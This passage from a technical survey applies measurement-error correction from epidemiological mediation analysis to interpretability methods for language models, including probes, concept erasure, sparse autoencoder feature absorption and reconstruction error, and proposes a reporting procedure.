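The regression compares prompts with the same label. But among prompts labelled singular, the model treats the noun as plural much more often when the extra sentence is present. The regression counts the resulting difference in the verb as a direct effect of the sentence.

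The same probe does worse with a rarer concept. If the exposure raised the concept's frequency from 2% to 10%, the regression would recover only 44% of the indirect effect, because many of the examples the probe labelled positive would be false positives.

The method fails on pairs such as "teacher" and "teachers", in which the exposure completely determines the concept. Any measurement error then makes the whole effect look direct, even at 99% accuracy, as it would with a noisy questionnaire. Interpretability researchers use many such pairs, which is one reason to intervene on the model instead of fitting a regression.

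### Other encodings of the concept

A simple intervention removes the probe's direction from the activation. If $\hat{w}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\hat{w}.$$

The analyst then runs the rest of the model on $h'$ and measures what changes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains this method, which researchers call amnesic probing. In a mediation analysis, the analyst would attribute to the concept whatever part of the exposure's effect disappears and treat the rest as direct.

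This split is wrong if the activation encodes the concept more than once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the activation is $h = (y, y)$, where $y$ is the concept, and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. If each coordinate contributes one unit of effect through later layers, half of the concept's effect survives the removal and is mistaken for a direct effect.

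Jiang tested for this by training a new probe after each removal, using small networks that learned tasks such as parity (tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd or even). In every case Jiang checked, the new probe recovered the original accuracy. For example, in a parity model based on Mamba, an architecture without attention, accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after it.

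A large drop in performance was no better evidence that the concept had been removed. On a task that involved counting nested brackets, removing one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. The drop showed only that the model was sensitive to that direction.

A more thorough method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The analyst trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang applied INLP to five architectures on parity and on a task that tracks the rearrangement of three items. Removing a single direction had reduced these models' accuracy by at most 4.9% of its original value, which on its own would have suggested that the concept barely mattered. Removing the full set eliminated between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy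 in nine of the ten cases, whereas removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 3.9%.

In two larger pretrained models, Jiang used INLP to remove up to 256 directions, but probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. The losses measured there are lower bounds on the losses from complete removal. In one run of the small Mamba model, probes did fall to chance, but the model still solved the task.

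That last result is possible because a linear probe cannot detect every encoding. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for singular nouns and either 1 or −1, equally often, for plural nouns. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe cannot distinguish them, but a later layer could identify the plural nouns by taking the absolute value.

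A linear probe can still detect a concept that has been weakened but not removed. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) studies a filter that shrinks the relevant directions without setting any to zero. New linear probes had an average balanced accuracy of 0.893 both before and after filtering, because a probe can make up for a smaller signal with larger weights. The model's later layers have fixed weights and cannot adjust in this way, so the filter may still change the output.

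### Correlated concepts

An intervention can also remove too much. Suppose an activation stores the subject's number in one coordinate and the number of a nearby noun in another. The two often agree in ordinary text, so a probe for the subject's number may learn the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The exposure changes both coordinates by 1, and the output weights them by 2 and 1, so the true effect through the subject's number is 2. Removing the probe's direction changes $(1, 1)$ to $(-0.12, 0.16)$, which lowers the output by 3.08. This estimate of the indirect effect is 54% larger than the true value.

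Removing more directions makes this kind of damage more likely. *LEACE* compares INLP with a new method, also called LEACE, which makes the smallest possible change that hides a concept from every linear classifier. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase part of speech from an activation in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and classifiers could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

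The two methods also suggested different mediators. Erasing the concept from one layer at a time did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. INLP had removed nearly half of the activation's 768 dimensions, so much of its effect may have been unrelated to parts of speech.

They then used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several larger models, and compared it with an older method called SAL. Both methods hide the concept from linear classifiers, but SAL changes the activations more. The table shows the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

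| Intervention | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |

In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose by 1.04 with LEACE and 2.55 with SAL, so an analyst using only SAL would have estimated an effect nearly two and a half times as large. The random control does not reveal this problem, because random directions rarely contain anything that correlates with parts of speech. LEACE may overestimate the effect too, because it also removes any part of another concept that is linearly predictable from the target.

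Patching a direction instead of removing it can also make the indirect effect look too large. Jiang cites work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showing that changing a subspace can move the output as if a concept had changed, when the effect runs through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

### Scoring interventions on both counts

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how complete and how selective interventions on BERT are. A complete intervention fully changes the target concept, and a selective one leaves other concepts alone. The target concept was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject. The other concept was the number of the noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys".

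Canby and colleagues trained separate validation probes to measure the two concepts, the grammatical number of the subject and that of the other noun, after each intervention. They trained these probes on sentences in which the two numbers were independent, so that a probe for one would not rely on the other. They left the natural correlation in the data for the interventions, as most researchers would. On unaltered final-layer activations, the probes were right 99.4% of the time for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun.

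Some interventions are meant to remove the subject's number, and others to switch it between singular and plural. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 at each method's best setting in the final layer. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the other two scores.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes number, linearly | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
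| RLACE | Removes number, linearly | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switches number, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches number, nonlinearly | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

After a complete removal, the validation probe would give singular and plural a probability of 50% each. INLP's completeness score of 0.33 means the probe still gave one of them about 83% on average. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but achieves perfect completeness.

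Canby and colleagues suggest that removal itself is the problem, because the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, and removing its number produces an activation that corresponds to no possible input. The validation probe wasn't trained on such activations, so its output on them may be unreliable. INLP's low score may therefore exaggerate how much information remains.

Switching also suits mediation analysis better, because the natural indirect effect is defined using the mediator's values under two exposures, and neither value is "no number". But even AlterRep scored only 0.72 for selectivity, so some of its effect could come from changes to the other noun. It was also the most reliable method only in the last three of BERT's 12 layers. In earlier layers, FGSM and two similar nonlinear methods did better, which suggests that BERT represents number less linearly there.

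Newer methods aim to remove nonlinear encodings too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a probe's accuracy falls nearly to chance in some settings. The concept became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the original activation, so thorough removal may again damage other concepts. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) contrasts linear methods, which have provable guarantees but remove concepts incompletely, with nonlinear ones, which work better in tests but offer few guarantees. Its own nonlinear method has guarantees under certain conditions on the data.

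Researchers can also build a check for selectivity into the outcome. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses stories in which someone removes an object from a box. The researchers used a probe to find a signal for removal and then erased that signal. They counted the intervention as fully successful only if the model listed the removed object again and still listed the other objects in the box. Erasing the signal worked at the word for the object but not at the word for the box. By Jiang's argument, the failure at the word for the box would be evidence against that location only if a newly trained probe could no longer read the signal there.

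### Features that miss particular words

A single SAE feature has the advantage that nobody chose its direction to fit a set of labels, but it can detect a concept less accurately than a probe. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and compared probes with the features most similar to them in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. None of the dictionaries performed as well as the probes. In dictionaries with few active features, the first-letter features tended to have few false positives but low sensitivity, while in those with many active features they tended to have high sensitivity but many false positives.

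Feature 6510 in a layer-3 dictionary seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but silent on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a probe could identify its first letter. Feature 1085 was active on "short" instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 was about five times as strong on "short" as feature 6510 was on the S words that activated it, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

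Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the model used this contribution. Ablating feature 1085 affected the answer far more than ablating any other feature. When they first removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating what remained of it had no significant effect. They use the term absorption for cases where a specific feature takes over part of a general one, which then fails to activate.

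Absorption occurs because it lets the dictionary use fewer features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles. Representing the word "short" with a separate feature for each direction takes two features of strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature of length 1 along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activation with strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41.

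Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial example with four true features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the dictionary stopped using the general feature whenever the specific one was present.

In mediation terms, absorption is differential misclassification. Suppose the exposure changes "dog" to another word, and the outcome is how strongly the model prefers the answer "S". For most words starting with S, feature 6510 becomes active and carries an effect that patching can detect. If the new word is "short", the feature is inactive before and after the change, so patching it has no effect. The true mediator is the same in both cases, but the chance that the feature measures it correctly depends on the word, which the exposure changes.

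Like the reporting shift in the therapy trial, this error can produce an indirect effect where none exists. Suppose the exposure replaces unusual words with common ones, half of the words start with S both before and after the replacement, and starting with S adds 4 units to the outcome. The feature has no false positives, but it detects 95% of the unusual S words and only 55% of the common ones, because many common words have their own features. The recorded share of S words therefore falls from 47.5% to 27.5%. A regression without an interaction term gives an indirect effect of −0.67 and a direct effect of 0.67, although both true effects are zero.

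The reconstruction error does not reveal this problem, because a dictionary can reconstruct "short" perfectly while feature 6510 is inactive. An analysis that included every feature would still capture the effect but would attribute it to the feature for "short". An analyst who used only feature 6510 to represent the first letter would count that effect as direct.

*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a different trade-off, in which a dictionary represents several specific concepts by their shared general direction. If $k$ specific concepts are active and each adds a part of size $\alpha$ to the shared direction, the general code becomes the cheaper one when the sparsity penalty exceeds

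$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two concepts and about 0.31 for five. In this case the specific parts go into the reconstruction error, so an exposure that changes "apple" to "pear" might act mainly through the error.

### How common absorption is

To count cases of absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the main first-letter features activated. They recorded absorption only if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer and its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. These criteria probably produce an undercount, because they exclude cases in which several features jointly represent the letter or the main feature activates only weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved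 the information about the letter to another position.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. The problem persists in newer designs. *AbsTopK* (2025) compares three kinds of dictionary in three models. The absorption scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 (converted back from the paper's inverted scale), and no kind was consistently best.

Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, had much less absorption than a standard design in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). With about 40 active features per token, the absorption rates were 0.05 and 0.49. The Matryoshka SAEs' reconstructions were slightly worse, so a dictionary with more reconstruction error can still be better for measuring a concept.

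Absorption may not explain every missed word. In a small follow-up experiment on words starting with E, researchers estimated how much each feature in a layer-5 dictionary contributed to the correct answer. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two features contributed about ten times as much as any other. But on roughly 20% of the prompts, another feature contributed the most, so a circuit that kept only those two would omit the most important feature on those prompts.

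If absorption were responsible, the substitute features should contain part of the main features' directions. But only 6% of them had a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with either main feature, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary. The researchers suggest that some substitutes may be backups that promote "E" when the main features do not.

The result is hard to compare directly with that of Chanin and colleagues, who measured similarity to a probe instead of to the main features. The follow-up used gradient-based estimates and did not check them by ablating the substitutes. But if the result holds, an analyst could not find the missing mediators by searching for features that resemble the main one.

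### A feature that predicts failure

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) looked for features that differed between GPT-2 Small's successes and failures. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The model succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts.

The feature most strongly associated with failure was number 17,491 in a layer-8 dictionary. Its automatically generated label was "cryptographic keys", and its average strength was about 56 times as high on failures as on successes. One of the eight objects in the prompts was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that contained it, compared with 19 of the other 255. Perhaps the word activated the wrong meaning of "key", which then interfered with the choice of name.

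Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this by setting the feature to zero on the 45 prompts. Accuracy fell by one prompt, from 6.7% to 4.4%, instead of rising. Because the feature was essentially inactive with every other object, setting it to zero also gave it roughly the value it would have had without "the keys". The experiment therefore estimates a natural indirect effect, with the wording as the exposure. Changing the object to "the keys" raised the failure rate by about 86 percentage points, and almost none of that increase passed through the feature.

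A regression could not have shown this because, as a yes-or-no mediator, the feature was almost a copy of the exposure. It was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, the same counts as among the prompts with "the keys".

The ablation may have failed because the damage happens before layer 8, or because several features carry it together. Moghadasi and Ghaderi mention both possibilities, and the second is the difficulty Jiang found with single directions. Nine other features were almost as strongly associated with failure as feature 17,491. When the researchers repeated the study with five sets of prompts, "the keys" caused failures on at least 75% of the relevant prompts each time, but feature 17,491 ranked first only once.

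They also trained classifiers to predict failure from different versions of the layer-8 activations. The scores are AUROCs, for which guessing would give 0.5.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| The 100 features most associated with failure | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activation, 768 numbers | 0.929 |

Together, the features predicted failure almost as well as the raw activation did, but the best single feature did much worse. The comparison may overstate how well the smaller sets of features predict failure, because the researchers seem to have ranked the features using all 300 prompts, including those they later used for testing. Much of the predictive signal was the presence of the word "keys", which any representation of the prompt would contain whether or not that representation helped cause the model's mistake.

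## Correcting or bounding the split

Statisticians can correct for a noisy mediator if they know how large the noise is, have several measurements of the mediator, or can find a variable that affects the outcome only through the mediator. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, know a dictionary's error exactly on every input, but they do not know how much of it belongs to the mediator.

### Reversing the bias

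In the therapy trial, a questionnaire with λ = 0.7 gave an indirect effect of 0.42 and a direct effect of 0.58. The method of moments solves the bias formulas for the true slopes:

$$\theta_2 = \frac{\theta_2^*}{\lambda}, \qquad \theta_1 = \theta_1^* - (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2\,\beta_1.$$

Dividing 0.42 by 0.7 gives an indirect effect of 0.60, and subtracting 0.3 × 0.60 from 0.58 gives a direct effect of 0.40, so the analyst recovers the true split. To use this method, the analyst must know λ and assume that the error is classical and nondifferential. An analyst who mistakenly used the questionnaire's marginal reliability of 0.82 would get an indirect effect of 0.51 instead of 0.60.

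Regression calibration replaces each score with a weighted average of the score and the group mean, with the weights chosen to best predict the true value. Regressing well-being on treatment and the predicted support gives slopes of 0.40 and 0.60. The two methods agree in a linear model without interaction. With an interaction, regression calibration is easier to apply, because the analyst uses the predicted value in the product term as well.

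Repeated measurements can supply the noise variance. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, give an example from a maternity clinic that took each woman's blood pressure every half hour. Based on the variation among readings from the same woman, the reliability of a single reading was 0.6. In an ordinary regression on one reading, a rise of 10 mmHg was associated with 1.18 μmol/L more creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Regression calibration raised this estimate to 2.04 μmol/L.

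Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) also needs the noise variance. The analyst adds more noise to the scores, records how the estimate changes, fits a curve to those changes and extends it back to zero noise. The expected results in the therapy trial are as follows.

| Noise variance relative to the original | Estimated indirect effect |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 2.5 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.37 |
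| 1 (the actual data) | 0.42 |
| 0 (extrapolated with a quadratic curve) | 0.55 |

The extrapolation falls short of 0.60 because the true relationship is not quadratic. Nab and Groenwold found the same weakness in simulations across a wide range of reliabilities and sample sizes. The median bias was −19.0% for SIMEX and 0.8% for regression calibration, even though both methods used correct information about the noise.

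Valeri compared all three methods in a linear model with an exposure-mediator interaction and λ at two thirds. The estimated direct effect was off by less than 1% with regression calibration, 16% with SIMEX and 23% with the method of moments. The method of moments did slightly better than regression calibration in a model with a yes-or-no outcome and no interaction.

### Using several measures or an instrument

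An analyst with several measures of the mediator can fit a latent variable model, which treats whatever the measures have in common as the true mediator. Suppose the trial used two questionnaires, each with λ = 0.7 and independent errors. Their scores would correlate at 0.7 within each treatment group, so the analyst could estimate λ from that correlation.

The method fails if the questionnaires share errors, for example because some patients rate everything generously. If two thirds of the noise variance were common to both, the scores would correlate at 0.9. The analyst would then divide 0.42 by 0.9 and get 0.47, leaving most of the bias in place.

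Tchetgen Tchetgen and Lin (2012), in *Robust Estimation of Pure/Natural Direct Effects with Mediator Measurement Error*, need neither repeated measures nor a value for λ. They use an instrument, a variable that affects the mediator but is related to the outcome only through it, after adjustment for the exposure and other covariates. Their three-stage least squares method works like this:

1. Regress the measured mediator on the exposure, the instrument and the other covariates, and compute each person's predicted mediator.
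2. Regress the outcome on the exposure, the predicted mediator, their product and the other covariates, leaving out the instrument. For each unexposed person, use these slopes and the measured mediator to predict the outcome under exposure, then subtract the actual outcome.
3. Among unexposed people, regress these differences on the instrument and the other covariates. The fitted values are the natural direct effects. Subtracting them from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

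The noise averages out in the first stage, so the predicted mediator is not attenuated. In the third stage, the noise is on the outcome side of the regression, where it causes no bias.

Suppose half of the patients in the trial live near a community centre, which raises their support by 0.5 points and affects their well-being in no other way. Among patients with the same treatment, those near the centre average 0.3 points higher in well-being. Each point of support therefore raises well-being by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 points, however noisy the questionnaire is.

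But if the centre also raised well-being directly by 0.1 points, the same calculation would give 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The analyst would report an indirect effect of 0.80 and a direct effect of 0.20. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Lin point out that analysts cannot verify the assumption from the observed data. Even a valid instrument can remain associated with the outcome after the analyst adjusts for a noisy mediator, so choosing an instrument depends on knowledge of the subject.

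### The cost in precision

Correction makes an estimate less precise. Dividing the indirect effect by 0.7 also divides its standard error by 0.7, and uncertainty about λ increases it further. In the blood pressure example, regression calibration nearly doubled the width of the 95% confidence interval.

Schuler and colleagues report an argument by Alison Ledgerwood and Patrick Shrout that a biased but more precise estimate is sometimes preferable, particularly for testing whether an indirect effect exists. This can also apply to estimating the effect's size. In the therapy trial, with λ known to be 0.7, the uncorrected estimate is too low by 0.18. If the uncorrected estimate's standard error is greater than about 0.18, its average squared error is smaller than the corrected estimate's. The correction is better in a trial large enough to bring that standard error below about 0.18.

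Neural network researchers can often generate thousands of prompts easily, so precision is less of an obstacle for them, but a large sample does not help if they use the wrong λ.

### Smoking and lung cancer again

When the noise variance is unknown, an analyst can repeat the correction with several plausible values. Valeri did this for the Massachusetts General Hospital study, which had 1,836 patients with lung cancer and 1,452 controls. The mediator was the square root of average cigarettes per day, and the model included an interaction between smoking and the gene variant. The table shows the regression calibration results for one variant, rs1051730.

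| Assumed λ | Direct odds ratio | Indirect odds ratio | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uncorrected) | 1.26 | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| 0.75 | 1.28 | 1.01 | 6.3% |
| 0.50 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 9.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 15.9% |

A second variant gave similar results, with the mediated share rising from 3.2% to 15.2%. Even if three quarters of the variance in reported smoking were noise, most of the association would not be mediated by the number of cigarettes smoked a day. Valeri therefore kept the original conclusion.

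The correction raised the direct effect slightly, although it would lower that effect in a simple linear model. When Valeri left out the interaction, the correction lowered the direct effect. The initial jump in the mediated share is also larger than noise alone would suggest, since 2.3% divided by 0.75 is about 3%. The uncorrected figures come from the earlier study by VanderWeele and colleagues, so differences between the two analyses may have contributed.

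None of this answers Pearce and Vandenbroucke's objection that cigarettes a day may be the wrong measure of smoking.

### Corrections in published studies

Few studies make any such check. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* identified 13 eligible epidemiological studies from that year, and only three addressed error in the mediator. Schuler and colleagues cite two broader reviews in which fewer than 5% of mediation studies included any sensitivity analysis.

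Corrections made a considerable difference in two of the three studies. One estimated how much of the effect of excess weight on heart disease passes through blood pressure, cholesterol and blood glucose. The researchers assumed that a single measurement of each captured 65% of its true variability. Correcting for this raised the mediated share from 47% to 69% for overweight people and from 52% to 73% for people with obesity.

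In the study of antipsychotic drugs, the uncorrected analysis attributed 9% of the difference in mortality to certain medical events. Under the error rates that Jackson and colleagues considered, the figure was between 15% and 45%. The third study, on oral cancer, varied the sensitivity and specificity of its measures of smoking, chewing tobacco and alcohol from 75% to 100% and found that the original analysis had slightly overestimated the direct effect.

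Interpretability research may be further behind. A limited search of preprints from June 2025 onward found no study that applied a formal measurement-error correction to dictionary features or probes, so the adaptations below are mostly inferences from the statistics literature.

### Bounding the features' share

With a dictionary, the analyst doesn't need to estimate λ, because they can compute the reconstruction error on both inputs and patch it directly. SIMEX is also unnecessary, because adding the error back to the reconstruction gives the original activation, which lets the analyst measure the effect at zero error instead of extrapolating to it.

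However, this gives the effect of the whole activation. The analyst usually wants the effect of a more specific mediator, such as the subject's grammatical number, which the chosen features may represent only in part. Some of the reconstruction error may belong to this mediator and the rest to something else.

Let $F$ be the effect of patching the chosen features, $E$ the effect of patching the error, and $TE$ the total effect. If effects add and a fraction $w$ of the error's effect belongs to the mediator, the mediator's share is

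$$\frac{F + wE}{TE}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

Counting the error outside the mediator sets $w$ to 0, and counting it inside sets $w$ to 1. If the total effect is 10, of which the features carry 4 and the error carries 1, the mediator's share is 40% in the first case and 50% in the second. The true share lies between these values, provided that every part of the error pushes the output in the same direction and the chosen features carry nothing unrelated to the mediator.

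The bounds fail when parts of the error's effect cancel each other. An effect of 1 might combine 3 units from the mediator with −2 from something unrelated. The mediator's true share would then be 70%, well above the upper bound. A reconstruction score cannot rule this out, because *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* proves that even a small error can cause a large bias.

If later layers are linear, and the missing part of the mediator is at right angles to the rest of the error, geometry gives a guaranteed range. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output and $\Delta\epsilon$ the change in the error between the two inputs. The missing part's effect must lie between

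$$\frac{g\cdot\Delta\epsilon - \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\epsilon\rVert}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{g\cdot\Delta\epsilon + \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\epsilon\rVert}{2}.$$

If the gradient has length 2 and the error's change has length 3, the range is −2.5 to 3.5. The mediator's share could then be anywhere from 15% to 75%. Such a range is valid but often too wide to be useful, because an activation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions in which effects can cancel.

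The two figures are also no longer guaranteed to be bounds if effects do not add. Suppose that patching the features alone changes the output by 4, patching the error alone changes it by 1, and patching both changes it by 8. The features contribute 4 if the analyst patches them first, but 7 if the error is already patched. Patching the features with only part of the error may give a result outside the range from 4 to 8. Vig and colleagues' results for neurons show how far real effects can depart from a simple sum.

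### Cancellation in TopK dictionaries

The design of a dictionary can cause cancellation. A TopK dictionary keeps only its highest-scoring features, so a tiny change in the activation can replace one active feature with another. The strength of the first drops to zero while the strength of the second jumps up from zero. Because the activation has hardly changed, the reconstruction error has to offset the resulting change in the reconstruction.

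*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often this happens in five pairs of published TopK dictionaries for small language models. Setting one feature to zero at one layer changed which features were active at the next in 74% to 89% of cases. The change from features entering or leaving the active set was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the activation's actual change, and the reconstruction error cancelled the excess.

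Li then tested two ways of predicting how an intervention changes the next layer's features. The standard method assumes the same features stay active, while Li's method also predicts which ones become active or inactive. For one pair of dictionaries, Li's method reduced the median error in predicted feature strengths, relative to the size of the true change, from 0.739 to 0.121.

Yet Li's method was worse than the standard one at predicting the model's behaviour. On a verb-agreement task, Li patched the predicted feature strengths into the model while holding the reconstruction error constant. The average error in the predicted change in output was 0.285 with Li's method and 0.146 with the standard one. Predicting no change would have given 0.237. More accurate feature strengths made the result worse because the experiment left out the change in the reconstruction error that normally offsets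 them.

With a TopK dictionary, the effect of patching features alone is therefore not a reliable lower limit. The problem was much smaller in a ReLU dictionary, which keeps every feature with a positive score. There, the features that entered or left accounted for a change only 4.5% as large as the change in the activation.

### Correcting for a probe's mistakes

Probes need a correction more like the epidemiologists', at least when the analyst uses them in a regression. The error rates have to come from labelled examples that the researcher did not use to train the probe. If $p^*$ is the share of prompts that the probe labels positive, the true share is

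$$p = \frac{p^* + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the earlier "sheep" example, where the probe had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the formula recovers the true shares of 70% and 30% from the recorded 64.5% and 30.5%. Correcting the regression slope for the same error rates raises it from 3.24 to 4. The corrected indirect effect is therefore 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with the original estimate of 1.10.

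Uncertainty about the error rates makes the corrected indirect effect uncertain too. If the researcher estimated the sensitivity from 100 plural examples, its 95% interval would run from about 84% to 96%. The corrected indirect effect would then range from 1.92 down to 1.37, or from 74% to 53% of the total effect, even if the specificity were known exactly.

The researcher should also estimate the error rates separately for each value of the exposure. In the earlier absorption example, the recorded shares were 47.5% and 27.5%, with sensitivities of 95% and 55%. Dividing each share by its own sensitivity gives 50% in both cases, which removes the false indirect effect, whereas dividing both by a single average sensitivity would not.

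*When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) proposes a correction that might suit probes. It splits the sample to correct for random variation in a model's predictions when a regression uses them in place of the true variable. The method assumes that the predictions are right on average for any given input, or else redefines the target as the model's average prediction. It could therefore help with errors that come from randomness in training a probe, but not with consistent errors on a whole class of words.

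A researcher could also use random changes to the concept's representation as an instrument and measure how the output responds. This requires the intervention to affect the output only through the concept, and none of the methods that Canby and colleagues compared was fully selective. An intervention that also changes the number of a nearby noun would fail for the same reason as a community centre that improves well-being directly.

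### Comparing dictionaries and circuits

Training a second dictionary from a different random start seems similar to giving patients a second questionnaire. Li tested how well attribution graphs transfer between such dictionaries, using six sets trained on Pythia-70M.

Only 20% of the feature directions in one dictionary adequately matched a single direction in another. But when Li rewrote each feature as a combination of several features from the other dictionary, the second graph reproduced 85% of the first graph's squared strength. This calculation covered the features active in the first dictionary but allowed any feature in the second. When Li allowed only the features active in the second dictionary, the figure fell to 47%.

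Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Restoring the tenth of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth. The two dictionaries thus contained much of the same information but selected different features to represent it. Comparing features one by one would underestimate how much the dictionaries agree, so comparing the total effect of a group of related features makes more sense.

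Agreement between dictionaries can also be misleading, because dictionaries that share a design, a training text and a penalty may miss the same features, just as two questionnaires may share a patient's tendency to be generous. *Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features, rates their reliability across training runs as weak, though it presents no data of its own. It also recommends checking whether other methods find the same features. A probe or a different type of dictionary would be a better second measure than a new random start, because it is less likely to repeat the first dictionary's errors.

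Comparing circuits across prompts instead measures how much they have in common. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks. They measured the share of each circuit made up of parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. The median share was 89% for attention heads and MLPs and 4% for individual neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the average share was 17% for SAE features and 9% for neurons.

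The dictionary was the same for every prompt, but the model may really use different features on different prompts, so these figures are not estimates of λ. On a task of choosing between two names, Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that most examples shared, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Removing each example's own most important features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. An analysis based only on the shared features would have missed much of what determines the answer.

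The choice of attribution method mattered too. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits of attention heads and MLPs for the same task, and the circuits had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Agreement between repeated analyses that use the same method can therefore reflect the method more than the task.

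Their feature circuits also held the reconstruction error constant, although it accounted for 6% to 53% of the variance, depending on the layer. Consistency across prompts would not show how much of the effect passed through that error.

### A reporting procedure

Suppose a researcher claims that twelve features at one layer carry the subject's grammatical number. The exposure is changing "teacher" to "teachers" in 100 pairs of prompts, and the outcome is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The table applies a possible reporting procedure to this invented circuit. The last column shows which steps are published practice and which are inferred from the statistics.

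| Step | Invented result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State the exposure, outcome, mediator and type of indirect effect | As above, with the natural indirect effect at baseline | Published guidelines for mediation analysis |
| Measure the total effect in the unaltered model | 5.0 | Published practice |
| Patch the features and the error separately | 2.0 and 0.8 | Published practice, as in Marks and colleagues |
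| Patch both together and compare with the sum | 3.0, compared with 2.8 | Inference |
| Report the share with the error outside, then inside, the mediator | 40% and 60% | Inference |
| Split the error and look for opposing effects | +1.4 from the linear part, −0.6 from the nonlinear part | Inference, using Engels and colleagues' published split |
| Examine individual prompts | On 20 of the 100 pairs, the features carry less than 10% of the effect | Published practice, as in Li and Subramani |
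| Repeat with a different type of dictionary | 46% and 58% | Inference |

The guidelines for the first step are called AGReMA. According to Schuler and colleagues, researchers who follow AGReMA should also explain how they measured each variable, state their assumptions and report sensitivity analyses.

In this example, the effects of the features and the error nearly add up to the total effect, but the two parts of the error have opposing effects. If the linear part belonged to the mediator and the nonlinear part did not, the features and the linear part together would carry about 3.4 of the 5.0 units, or 68%. The researcher therefore cannot present 60% as an upper limit. Finding no opposing effects would have supported that limit without proving it, because effects can also cancel within each part.

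The researcher should report the effects themselves as well as the percentages, because a share becomes meaningless when the total effect is close to zero. A fair summary would be: "The twelve features carry 2.0 of the 5.0 units (40%), or 3.0 units (60%) together with the reconstruction error. Parts of the error have opposing effects, so the share carried by grammatical number could lie outside this range. A second type of dictionary gave 46% and 58%. On a fifth of the prompts, the features carried little of the effect."
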